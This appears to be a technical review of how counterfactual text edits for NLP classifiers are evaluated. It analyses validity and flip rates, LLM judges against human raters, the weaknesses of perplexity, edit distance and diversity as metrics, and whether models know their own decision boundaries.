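Another *iFlip* example shows how small such a change can be. The premise describes a man in a business suit silently meditating in front of a camera, and the hypothesis describes a businessman giving a heated interview. Over five rounds of rewriting, the classifier predicted neutral, contradiction, neutral, contradiction and neutral. The five versions are identical in print, but they presumably differed in some small detail such as spacing, since a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input. Two of the five would count as valid counterfactuals.

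An adversarial example is a text edited to change a classifier's prediction while its true label stays the same. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) distinguishes it from a counterfactual, which should change the true label. Both are small, fluent edits that flip a prediction, and some papers confuse them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and can be told apart only by the meaning of the change. The optimisation problem at the start of this report supports their argument. It has no term for the true label, so an adversarial example can solve it perfectly.

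Searching for small edits favours adversarial examples. If a classifier relies on a review's rating, a one-word edit is enough to flip its prediction, while changing the review's meaning for a reader may take a dozen words. A method that keeps the shortest successful edit will tend to find such a shortcut if there is one.

One way to detect such edits is to test them on a second classifier, which may not have the same weakness. Wang, Wang and Feldhus measured how often edits selected or written for BERT changed the predictions of RoBERTa, a related model trained for the same tasks. The table gives the flip rates, in per cent, for edits that Llama3.3-70B made using *iFlip* with written feedback and using FIZLE, here a plain prompt with no step for checking the edits against the classifier.

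| Task | *iFlip*, BERT | *iFlip*, RoBERTa | Plain prompt, BERT | Plain prompt, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6 | 94.2 | 92.4 | 95.6 |
| News topics | 90.0 | 78.2 | 41.6 | 34.5 |
| Inference, editing the premise | 56.6 | 62.4 | 40.2 | 75.9 |
| Inference, editing the hypothesis | 68.0 | 72.6 | 53.4 | 82.1 |

On reviews and news, *iFlip* loses 5 to 12 points when RoBERTa replaces BERT as the classifier, which suggests that some of its flips depended on quirks of BERT. That can't explain the results on inference, where both methods score higher with RoBERTa, possibly because RoBERTa is easier to flip there. More awkwardly, the ranking also changes. *iFlip* scores higher than the plain prompt in every row when BERT assigns the labels, but the plain prompt scores higher in three of the four when RoBERTa does. Someone choosing a generator by its validity score could therefore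 pick either one, depending on the classifier.

If the label also flips under a different classifier, that is better evidence that the text's meaning changed, but it is not proof, because two classifiers trained on the same reviews can learn the same shortcut.

### CREST's near-human score

For CREST's 2023 results, Treviso and colleagues had an off-the-shelf RoBERTa classifier label CREST's edits of film reviews from the standard IMDB collection, and counted how often it predicted the intended label. With half the words hidden, CREST scored 93.24%, while the human edits collected by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton scored 93.44%. At first sight, these results suggest that the problem of validity was solved.

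The same classifier labelled 97.95% of the unedited reviews correctly, so the human edits were harder for it to classify. Kaushik and colleagues had checked that their edits changed the label. If nearly all of them did, most of the 6.6% of human edits counted as invalid are the classifier's mistakes, and we can't conclude anything from the 0.2-point gap between people and CREST. CREST could also reach the same score with fewer valid texts if the classifier wrongly accepted enough invalid ones. The doctoral students who rated a sample preferred the human edits.

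CREST's validity score also depends heavily on how much of a text it may rewrite. With 30% of the words hidden, as in its training experiments, validity on film reviews was only 75.82%.

Treviso and colleagues then kept only the edits to which the predictor in CREST's masker gave the intended label. Validity rose from 75.82% to 86.36% at 30% masking. At 50% masking it rose from 93.24% to 97.36%, higher than the score for human edits. On inference pairs at 30% masking, it rose from 75.45% to 96.39%.

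Filtering raises the score by removing failures from the total, without improving any text. In the training experiments, the filter kept about 85% of the edited film reviews made at 30% masking. Before filtering, RoBERTa accepted about 76 of every 100 edited test reviews. If the filter kept the same share of these, 85 remained, and RoBERTa accepted about 73 of them. About half of the edits that RoBERTa rejected, 12 out of 24, would therefore have passed the filter.

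The true number of bad edits that got through may be higher, because the filter and the judge are not independent. The predictor and CREST's editor were both trained on IMDB reviews, and the RoBERTa judge is a classifier for the same collection. If all three associate "very funny" with positive reviews, the editor will insert the phrase, the filter will keep the edit and the judge will count it as valid. The review whose writer found the film very funny but is still screwed up from it 17 years later would probably pass both the filter and the judge.

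### How well do judge models agree with people?

*Truth or Twist?* is the most direct test of judge models on counterfactual text. It uses edits generated with two prompting methods, FIZLE and FLARE. In its version of FIZLE, the model identifies key words and then uses them to write the edit. In FLARE, the model names the text's underlying features, finds the words connected with them and changes as few of those words as possible. The study ran both methods on five generators, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The texts were news articles on four topics, sentences from film reviews, and inference pairs.

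Fifteen models served as judges. They included the five generators, a larger Qwen model, unrelated models such as Phi4-14B, and "distilled" models, which were trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The other two were BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset.

To collect human labels, the authors recruited 90 native English speakers and sampled 45 items per dataset, along with each generator's edits of those items. Each participant chose the best label for each of 15 edits. Agreement between raters was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. With two equally common labels, 0.55 would mean agreeing on about 78% of the texts. When no label had a majority, the authors chose the label themselves.

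The reported numbers are not quite consistent. Two methods, five generators and 45 items from each of three datasets make 1,350 texts. Ninety people labelling 15 texts each also make 1,350 labels, or one per text, but every text reportedly had at least two raters. Some participants may have labelled more than 15, but the human rates are probably less reliable than their two decimal places suggest.

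Even the best judge's flip rates differed from the human ones by an average of 22.78%, apparently in percentage points. The authors conclude that a fully automatic pipeline for training data is not good enough and people need to be involved.

It is harder to tell whether the judges were too generous or too strict, because the paper's description of its main table conflicts with the table's numbers. The authors describe each difference as the judge's rate minus the human rate. But people found a flip in every inference edit, and the differences for inference are all positive, so the judges' rates would have to be above 100%. For one set of sentiment edits, an appendix lists a human rate of 62.22% and a judge's rate of 85.80%, and the main table lists a difference of −23.58, so the subtraction must be human minus judge. The directions of error below are inferred from this arithmetic, but they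 fit the authors' remark that models report fewer flips than people on inference.

On this reading, the judges mostly overcounted flips on sentiment and undercounted them on inference. In a typical case, Qwen2.5-7B classed 86% of its own FIZLE edits as flips on sentiment, where people found 62%, and 56% on inference, where people found 100%. On news it classed 60% as flips, where people found 80%, and most of the other judges also undercounted flips on that task.

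The human rates on sentiment are low in absolute terms, from 42% to 73% depending on the generator and method. Random labelling would give 50% on average. Either the generators often failed at one of the easiest tasks in the field, or the raters were careless. The raters labelled only counterfactuals, so we can't tell how often they would have mislabelled an ordinary review.

### Does a more accurate classifier make a better judge?

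The fine-tuned classifiers were worse judges than their accuracy on the task would suggest. For each kind of judge, the number of times it came closest to the human rate was divided by the number of times it came furthest from it. This ratio was 2.17 for independent models without fine-tuning and 0.54 for the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa.

The gap was largest on news. On ordinary articles, BERT scored 95% and Phi4-14B 80%. People accepted 80% of the FIZLE edits by Qwen2.5-7B, while Phi4-14B accepted 61% and BERT only 35%. The authors suspect that training on the same dataset biased the fine-tuned judges. For example, a fine-tuned classifier may have learned that a baseball team's name means sport, a rule that works well on real articles but poorly on those edited to be about something else.

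However, the advice to avoid fine-tuned judges should not be applied to every task. The table contains ten comparisons per task, one for each generator and method. A fine-tuned judge's score was furthest from the human score in nine comparisons on news, but in none on sentiment. A small human-labelled sample from the task is a better guide to choosing a judge than task accuracy or a general rule.

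Some edits have no correct label. Llama3-70B was asked to turn a baseball report into a business story, and it wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out "14 deals" and that his team ended a losing streak "in the stock market". One of the distilled models judging the text first suggested sport, then cited the stock market, called the text confusing and answered business. A person might choose either label. The flip rate has no category for nonsense, so it must count a text like this as a success or a failure.

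The authors also trained small BERT classifiers on 500 original texts plus their counterfactuals, using labels from different judges. On human-labelled news edits, judges that agreed better with people tended to produce better classifiers, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.41. The correlation was weak on the other two tasks. On ordinary news and sentiment texts, labels from the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa generally worked best, even though these judges agreed poorly with people on news. The authors attribute this to the similar architecture of judge and classifier. Another likely reason is that the fine-tuned judges' labels passed on some of what they had learned from the task's training data.

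### Can 100% be right?

The human flip rate on inference was 100% for both methods and all five generators, with no failures in 450 edits. This is hard to believe, because even if 99% of such edits truly changed the label, the chance of finding no failures in 450 would be about 1%. In the study of six languages, generators from the same two model families sometimes failed by returning an inference pair unchanged.

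The authors suggest that inserted keywords strongly influenced the raters, while the models reasoned more carefully about the whole pair. That could explain a high rate, but hardly a perfect one. The instructions may have contributed, because they described the texts as "explanations" in a study of how people simulate a model's behaviour and asked participants to choose a label based solely on those explanations. Someone who takes a text for an explanation may look for the label it seems designed to suggest, instead of working out whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Random guessing can't explain the result, since with three labels it would match the original's label a third of the time. A mistake in processing the data is also possible.

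If the true rate is well below 100%, the judges' apparent strictness on inference shrinks or disappears, and the average gap of 22.78% also changes. The finding that judges overstate flips on sentiment is safer because it does not depend on the inference figures.

### Rewriting until the label flips

A validity score changes its meaning again when the generator uses it to select texts. *iFlip* makes up to six attempts and stops at the first that flips the explained model's prediction. Wang, Wang and Feldhus track this with a measure called flip@k, the share of texts with at least one successful attempt in the first k rounds. It can only rise with k. If every attempt had an independent chance p of flipping the label, the expected share after k attempts would be

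1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the validity score is 30% with one attempt per text and 88% with six, though the generator is no better. Real attempts are not independent, because some texts fail on every attempt, but extra attempts can still raise the score.

The paper's own experiments suggest that the flip rate depends heavily on when rewriting stops. With OLMo2-7B as the generator and the classifier's confidence as feedback, *iFlip* flipped 96% of film reviews when it stopped after a success. When it kept rewriting, the rate fell to 68% because later versions undid earlier flips. On inference premises, the rate fell from 66% to 34%.

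At least in this setting, another attempt helped more than accurate feedback. Telling the generator which words had most influenced the classifier, as measured by a common method called SHAP, gave 59% on premises, while giving it random words gave 67%.

This kind of selection is legitimate when the goal is explanation. The claim is that a particular edit changes a particular model's prediction, and running that model is the right way to check it. The number of failed attempts beforehand doesn't matter. A flip rate of 99.6% means that *iFlip* can nearly always find such an edit, but it doesn't measure whether the edit is a good explanation.

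Using a classifier's prediction to validate training labels is circular. A new label is right if a careful reader would give it to the text, but the only evidence is the prediction that the generator was meant to change. Some texts pass because their meaning really changed, and others because the classifier is wrong. The more attempts the generator gets, the more likely it is to produce a text of the second kind. If a similar classifier is then trained on the texts that pass, it learns to repeat the first classifier's mistakes.

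The training results for *iFlip* fit this concern on one task but not the other. Adding its OLMo2-7B edits to a classifier's training data raised accuracy on film reviews from 78% to between 88% and 93%, depending on the feedback; human edits raised it to 93%. So the circularity did little visible harm on this task, which was easy and where most flips were probably real.

In natural language inference, edits to the hypothesis flipped BERT's prediction in 74% to 83% of cases. But this high flip rate did not bring a large gain in accuracy, which was 37% to 44% with these edits, compared with 41% without any counterfactuals and 58% with human ones. Wrong labels are one plausible cause of the low accuracy, though a lack of variety in the edits could have a similar effect.

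To avoid circular evaluation, the final check has to come from people, or at least from a judge that took no part in generating or filtering the texts.

### When a judge's errors cancel out

Even an independent judge can report nearly the right validity and still leave many wrong labels. Suppose a generator writes 100 counterfactuals, of which 70 are truly valid. The judge accepts 90% of the valid ones and 40% of the invalid ones:

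| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly valid | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Truly invalid | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The judge's validity score is 75%, which is close to the true 70%. But 12 of the 75 texts it accepts (16%) have the wrong label, and keeping the accepted texts as training data would keep those errors. Scoring the 75 texts again with the same judge would give a validity of 100% despite the 12 wrong labels.

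The total looks good because the errors partly cancel. The judge wrongly accepts 12 texts and wrongly rejects 7, so its count is only 5 too high. In the notation of Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, θ is the true share of valid texts, q₁ is the share of valid texts that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of invalid texts that it rejects. The expected score p is

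p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

In our example, this is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.75. The judge's errors cancel exactly when θ is 80%. The score is too high when θ is below that (30% would appear as 55%) and too low when θ is above it (95% would appear as 87.5%), so generators look more alike than they are. Even at 80%, 8 of every 80 accepted texts would have the wrong label.

If people label a sample of texts that the judge has also labelled, they can estimate q₁ and q₀ and solve for θ:

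θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here that gives 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, the true value. The method dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, where tests also make two kinds of error.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge accepts valid and invalid texts at similar rates. With a denominator of 0.5, every point of error in the raw score becomes two points in the corrected one. Suppose people label 100 valid and 100 invalid texts to estimate such a judge's error rates, and the judge then scores a very large collection. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% confidence interval for the true validity would run from about 60% to 80%. If the same people instead labelled 200 texts drawn at random and ignored the judge, the interval would be narrower, about 64% to 76%,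 so a judge this weak isn't worth correcting.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the texts being scored as on the labelled sample. This is doubtful when the sample comes from another generator. In *Truth or Twist?*, the fine-tuned BERT accepted 35% of Qwen2.5-7B's news edits made with FIZLE and 53% of Qwen2.5-32B's, while people accepted 80% and 62%. If BERT was better than chance and its error rates were constant, its score should have fallen too. With 45 texts per generator, some of this could be noise, but it is a good reason to label a new sample for each generator.

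Even a perfect correction would fix only the percentage. We would know that 12 of the 75 accepted texts probably have the wrong label, but someone would still have to read the texts to find out which ones.

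## What do fluency, closeness and diversity scores measure?

A validity score covers only the label. Researchers mostly measure fluency, closeness and diversity with formulas that need no human reader. These formulas are easy to run and repeatable, but each measures something narrower than its name suggests.

The usual fluency score is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. The model works from left to right and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens, then

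PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a language model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 0.001^(−1/4), or about 5.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 5.6 equally likely words. Papers report low perplexity as high fluency.

Suppose the text repeats its four words. Language models are good at continuing a repetition, so each repeated word might have a probability of 0.9. The perplexity falls to about 2.5, although the text is worse. Even if the first repeated word had a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would still fall to 4.4.

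Averaging also hides isolated errors in long texts. Suppose an editor replaces a word of probability 0.1 with an absurd one of probability 0.0001, and the probabilities of the other words stay the same. Perplexity rises by only about 4% in a review of 184 tokens, the average length in CREST's test set, but more than doubles in a sentence of eight tokens. In the review where CREST turned the physicists' birdie into a "junkie", that word would raise perplexity very little.

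Perplexity is still a standard score despite these problems. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to score the fluency of *iFlip*'s edits. *Macro* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals in several languages, uses a multilingual model in the same way.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 large to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated highly. If perplexity measured quality, the passages should have had similar values.

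Perplexity scores varied widely, especially for passages shorter than 25 tokens, most of which scored between 100 and 1,000. Longer passages scored lower. In one example, two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 together, partly because the first sentence makes the second easier to predict. This sensitivity to length is a problem for natural language inference, where the edited sentences in CREST's tests average only seven or eight tokens.

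The researchers then damaged the passages on purpose. Repeating the last five tokens once cut the mean perplexity from 412 to 50, and repeating the last ten tokens twelve times cut it to 4.8.

Part of that first drop comes from using a mean, which a few extreme values can dominate. When the researchers repeated only the final token, perplexity rose for 70% of the passages, as it should, but the mean still fell from 412 to 235. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) reports the median instead, which is less sensitive to outliers. But a median would not have solved the problem with longer repetitions, because after three repeats of the last five tokens, perplexity rose for fewer than 1% of the passages.

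Removing the final punctuation mark also raised the mean, from 169 to 280 on a slightly different selection of passages, though few readers would care about a missing full stop. This could distort comparisons between generators. Four of the six MiCE inference edits that Treviso and colleagues print have no final full stop, while all six of CREST's do.

A newer study, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness in text from current models. The researchers pushed language models to write about a chosen concept, such as carrots, by prompting them, fine-tuning them or changing their internal activations. A larger model rated the fluency of the results from 0 to 2, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on about 1,200 texts (a kappa of 0.62).

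Across 48 combinations of model and method, average perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with average fluency. The paper prints five texts with their scores. The one with the best (lowest) perplexity, 4.29, just repeats "carrots are carrot", while the one with the worst, 50.31, is the odd but grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?"

A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, so repetition lowers it. The correlation probably overstates how well the ratio measures fluency, because the rating instructions gave repetition as an example of poor fluency and some of the methods produced a lot of it. Counterfactual edits usually fail in other ways. For example, one of CREST's negative reviews contains the sentence "The acting is awful to me as any fifteen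 year-old as I can", which is nonsense but has a high type-token ratio.

### Whose English counts as fluent?

A model's probabilities depend on its training text, so perplexity should be higher for kinds of English that are rare in that text. Several studies confirm this for dialect. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the model Gopher, found higher perplexity on tweets in African American-aligned English than on tweets in White-aligned English at every model size. The gap did not close in larger models because they improved on both sets at about the same rate.

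The two sets of tweets may also have differed in subject. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) avoids most of this problem by comparing reasoning problems in standard English with versions that people rewrote in African American Vernacular English. All three models tested had higher perplexity on the dialect versions.

*Classist Tools* (2024) found a similar pattern for social class, with higher perplexity for the dialogue of lower-class characters in British and American shows. This is weaker evidence about real speakers because scriptwriters invented the dialogue, and lower-class characters may also talk about different things from other characters.

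The effect on people writing in a second language is harder to predict. Their grammatical errors should raise perplexity, but a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences should lower it. A low score could therefore reflect plain writing as easily as good writing.

Because of the dialect gap, replacing a phrase in African American English with a standard English one will probably lower a counterfactual's perplexity and make the edit appear more fluent, even though it no longer fits the writer's voice. Choosing the edit with the lowest perplexity would encourage such replacements.

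*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a test that could detect this. The test takes contexts in African American English and in standard English, and measures a model's perplexity on a continuation of each context in each dialect. A model without a bias towards standard English should assign a higher probability to the matching continuation in both cases. Researchers could run the same test on a fluency scorer before using it on reviews or social media posts.

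### CREST's perplexity and its human raters

When CREST rewrote film reviews with half of the words hidden, its edits had a perplexity of 50.69 under GPT-2 large, compared with 72.89 for human edits and 66.51 for the original reviews. Lower perplexity is treated as greater fluency, so CREST's edits counted as more fluent than both the human edits and the original reviews.

Wang and colleagues, in their six-language study, describe fluency as how closely a counterfactual resembles human-written text. That definition can't explain the result, because an edit can't resemble real reviews more closely than real reviews do. The result does make sense if perplexity measures predictability, because CREST's editor searches for the most probable text, and words that are probable for T5 will often be probable for GPT-2 as well. Repetition is a less likely explanation, since CREST's settings prevent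 the editor from repeating any two-token sequence.

*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) reports a similar result for biographies converted into numerical representations and back into text with no deliberate changes. The reconstructions had lower perplexity than the originals, and the paper suggests that the process had simplified them.

Treviso and colleagues also had two doctoral students rate 50 examples from the film reviews and two others rate 50 from the inference data. The raters saw the original text and its label, then rated human, CREST and MiCE edits in random order without knowing which was which. They scored each edit from 1 to 5 for validity and for naturalness, which covered style, tone and grammar. The table shows their average ratings beside the perplexities from the main experiment, with half of the words hidden for both CREST and MiCE.

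| Edits | Reviews: perplexity | Reviews: naturalness | Reviews: validity | Inference: perplexity | Inference: naturalness | Inference: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 72.89 | 4.36 | 4.60 | 65.25 | 4.90 | 4.89 |
| CREST | 50.69 | 3.44 | 4.06 | 62.60 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| MiCE | 89.92 | 2.29 | 2.76 | 68.32 | 4.71 | 4.35 |

On reviews, the raters found the human edits clearly more natural than CREST's, even though CREST's had better perplexity scores. They also rated the human edits more valid, although the automatic validity scores were almost equal. On inference, the human edits and CREST's tied. Most of those ratings must have been fives, so the scale left little room to show a difference.

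Individual ratings are imprecise. For CREST's reviews, the reported agreement of 0.76 means the two raters differed by about one point on average, compared with 1.6 points if they had chosen scores at random. But the 0.92-point gap in naturalness between human and CREST edits is an average over 50 examples and two raters, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Perplexity did match the raters' ranking of CREST above MiCE on both tasks. This suggests that it can detect badly broken text, even if it can't distinguish a good human edit from a bland automatic one.

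However, this comparison used a modified version of Ross and colleagues' MiCE. Treviso and colleagues had turned off its search for the smallest successful edit and hidden half of the words. The edited reviews averaged only 116 tokens, more than a third shorter than the typical review. With the search turned on, MiCE's perplexity was 76.72 instead of 89.92, and the raters might have liked those edits better too.

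### Closeness counts words, not consequences

The most common closeness score is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "A woman is playing tennis" to "A woman is playing basketball" takes one word substitution. Dividing by the five words in the sentence gives a normalised distance of 0.2.

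Closeness scores count every changed word equally, whatever it means. The tennis edit makes a true statement false with a single substitution, as the task requires, but a single substitution that changes a fact for no reason would get the same score.

*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark that compares several generators on the same texts, gives the example of a review whose writer saw a "terrible" film 17 years ago. GBDA, a method designed for adversarial attacks, changed "17" to "30", which has nothing to do with whether the review is positive. Edit distance counts this as one substitution, the same as replacing "terrible".

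Embedding similarity tries to compare meanings instead. An encoder model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

similarity(x, c) = e(x) · e(c) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(c)‖)

A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Synonyms lower the score only slightly, which makes this measure better than counting words. But two sentences about the same subject can have similar embeddings and opposite meanings. When OLMo2-7B edited inference hypotheses using *iFlip* and the classifier's confidence, the edits changed the predicted label in 83% of cases, yet their average similarity to the originals was 0.87.

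On news articles, the score has the opposite problem, because a valid edit has to change the topic and therefore much of the meaning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the highest similarity on news was 0.86, for a plain prompt to Qwen3-32B that changed the label only 16% of the time. The highest rate of label changes, 97.5%, came with a similarity of about 0.46. An unchanged copy would score 1, so similarity is only useful for comparing edits that succeed.

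The reward for copying was even clearer in an earlier experiment on stories. In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) changed the second sentence of five-sentence stories and had models rewrite the ending with as few edits as possible. They scored the endings with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts, in this case endings rewritten by people.

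In one story, Rob trips over another player in a football match, apologises and plays the best game of his life. One sentence is then changed so that he is learning the guitar instead. A fine-tuned GPT-2 put musical words into the football story, writing that he "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song", apologised to "the other person" and played the best song of his life.

Of the 14 models, the one with the highest BLEU score, 80.09, had the lowest human rating for respecting the changed fact, 1.46 out of 3. Endings written by people had a lower BLEU score, 65.12, but raters gave them 2.52 for respecting the change. Across 800 endings, BLEU correlated at 0.68 with ratings of how well the new ending kept to the original plot, and at −0.18 with ratings of whether it respected the change. The human reference endings were light edits of the originals, so a near copy of the original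 ending overlapped heavily with them.

### Diversity is often closeness upside down

Self-BLEU, a common diversity score, uses BLEU to compare each generated text in a set with the others, then averages the results. A low score means that the texts share few word sequences.

Papers differ in which texts they compare to measure diversity. Nguyen and colleagues take two edits of the same original and count the token changes between them. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) defines diversity as variation among the generated samples but calculates it from the BLEU score between each sample and its original, which makes it a closeness score with the direction reversed.

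CREST's diversity score also adds almost nothing to its closeness score. Across the eight sets of edited reviews in Treviso and colleagues' main comparison, self-BLEU and normalised edit distance have a correlation of −0.98. The human edits are the closest to the originals, with an edit distance of 0.14, and the least diverse, with a self-BLEU of 81.67. CREST with half of the words hidden is the furthest from the originals, at 0.66, and nearly the most diverse, at 23.08.

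Diversity and closeness are connected even when the diversity score compares two edits with each other. If one edit changes 10 words of a review and another changes 15, the two edits can differ by at most 25 words. Small edits therefore limit diversity, and Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between diversity and distance from the original. High diversity and large edits in the same paper are therefore not separate findings about its generator.

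Edits with varied wording can still share the same error. In the CEval versions of the "terrible" review, an expert and a crowd worker both wrote that the film was "incredible" and "pure gold". Their edits overlap heavily, but both repaired the ending, so that the viewer is excited by the film instead of "screwed up from it". The MiCE edit describes the film as "pretty" and "pure genius", and the CREST edit describes it as "definitely worth seeing". These two edits have less in common, but in both the viewer is still screwed up by the film. A diversity score would be higher for the second pair.

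### No method leads on every criterion

Since the criteria conflict, changing one setting can improve some scores and worsen others. When CREST hides 50% of a review's words instead of 30%, the validity of its counterfactuals rises and their perplexity falls from 67.29 to 50.69. But their normalised edit distance doubles from 0.33 to 0.66, which makes the result closer to a new review of the same film than to a minimal edit.

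Heavier masking did not improve perplexity in every case. On inference pairs, CREST's perplexity hardly changed, from 62.00 to 62.60, and on reviews, MiCE's got worse. CREST's perplexity on reviews may have improved because the editor replaces more of the reviewer's own prose with predictable phrases, or because longer gaps give it more room to write something coherent. The human raters saw only the version with 50% masking, so their ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

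CEval gives the broadest comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tested methods including MiCE, CREST, GBDA and Llama 2 on inference pairs and on 488 film reviews that also had human edits. They gave Llama 2 a simple prompt with one worked example. GPT-3.5 rated grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5, and the table's last column gives the average for the reviews.

| Edits of film reviews | Flip rate (%) | Perplexity | Tokens changed | Diversity | Text quality |
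|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 70 | 41.3 | 73.9 | 61.6 | 3.14 |
| MiCE | 100 | 62.1 | 38.5 | 48.4 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97 | 84.1 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71 | 44.7 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 2.27 |
| Human experts | 81 | 56.2 | 29.3 | 38.7 | 2.96 |
| Crowd workers | 85 | 52.4 | 25.0 | 38.7 | 2.93 |

No method scored best on every measure. MiCE changed the label every time and made the smallest edits of the four generators, but Llama 2 wrote better text. CREST was the most diverse, as expected from the size of its edits. MiCE and GBDA had an advantage on flip rate because both have access to the classifier. The average number of tokens changed covers only successful edits, so it omits any difficult reviews on which a generator failed.

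Perplexity and text-quality ratings differ most for CREST, which has the second-best perplexity of the six groups but the worst text quality. On inference pairs, MiCE had the worst perplexity, 160, but a higher quality rating than CREST or GBDA. Someone looking for the most fluent generator could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used.

GPT-3.5 also rated MiCE above CREST on reviews, while Treviso and colleagues' human raters preferred CREST. The most likely reason is that CEval ran MiCE with its search for small edits turned on, while the human study had it turned off. But GPT-3.5 may also be biased. It rated Llama 2's edits above those of both human groups, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest studying whether language models are biased as evaluators. Mistral-7B ranked the six groups in nearly the same order, but this doesn't rule out bias, because both models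 may favor text written by a language model.

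## Can generated counterfactuals be trusted to explain a model's decisions?

Running the explained model on a counterfactual shows whether the edit changes the model's decision. But people who ask for an explanation usually want to know what the model relied on, and an edit that changes the decision can mislead them about this when a second model wrote it.

Suppose a film-review classifier gives each word a score and predicts "positive" when the total is above zero. "Sequel" scores −3, "slow" −1, "moving" and "gripping" +2 each, and every other word 0. The review "The sequel is slow but moving" scores −2, so the prediction is negative. Three possible edits would change it:

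| Edited review | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The sequel is gripping and moving | +1 | Positive |
| The film is slow but moving | +1 | Positive |
| The film is gripping and moving | +4 | Positive |

A generator asked for a positive version will probably write the first edit, and a reader will conclude that the slow pace caused the negative prediction. But "The sequel is moving", without the complaint about pace, still scores −1. The negative prediction comes mainly from the word "sequel", which the second edit would show by changing only that word. The generator is unlikely to propose that edit, because "film" is no more positive than "sequel". The third edit also removes "sequel", but few readers would notice, since "gripping" already seems to explain the flip.

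The edits a reader sees depend on both the generator and the explained model, and the result alone can't separate these two causes, so they are confounded. An edit appears only if it is probable enough for the generator to write it and it then changes the explained model's decision. *iFlip* tests each candidate on the explained model, which checks only the second condition. If the generator would replace "sequel" with "film" once in a thousand attempts, six attempts would have about a 0.6% chance of producing that edit. The absence of edits to a word is therefore very weak evidence that the word doesn't matter.

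Extra changes are the easier problem to fix. We can apply each change to the original separately and run the classifier again. For the third edit, this would show that replacing either "sequel" or "slow but" alone is enough to flip the prediction. Edits that the generator never proposes must come from another source, such as a second generator or a program that deletes one word at a time. MiCE partly avoids this problem because it uses the explained model's gradients to choose which words to hide. It might well hide "sequel", and almost any replacement would then flip the prediction.

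*Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the explained model so that the edits that change its decisions are plausible. If a classifier no longer reacts to words like "sequel", it matters less that generators miss them. But this doesn't help explain a model that is already in use.

### When a model edits its own input

Using the same model to make the decision and write the edit seems to remove the confound, but the model then has to predict its own response to a text it has not yet been given. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this.

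Ordinary text can be edited in too many ways to find the smallest edit that changes a model's prediction, so Mayne and colleagues used small artificial tables that contain every possible input. Their house-price table combines one to five bedrooms, one to four bathrooms, one to four floors and 20 sizes, which makes 1,600 houses. A template turns each row into a sentence or two, and the model predicts whether the house costs more than $1.5 million. The second table has 1,920 people, and the model predicts whether each person's income is above or below $50,000 based on age and education. The third has 1,936 patients who may have heart disease.

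The researchers collected each model's prediction for every row, which gave them its complete decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. They then showed the model its own prediction for a row and asked it to revise the input so that it would have predicted the opposite. To check the revision, they gave it to the same model in a new conversation, so that the first answer could not influence the second.

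They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions. Adding one bedroom uses a quarter of the bedroom range, and there are four features, so the distance is 0.0625. The main score is the excess distance:

excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, closest valid edit)

A score of 0 means that the model's edit was as small as possible. A score of 1 would mean that the edit overshot the smallest possible one by the full width of the table.

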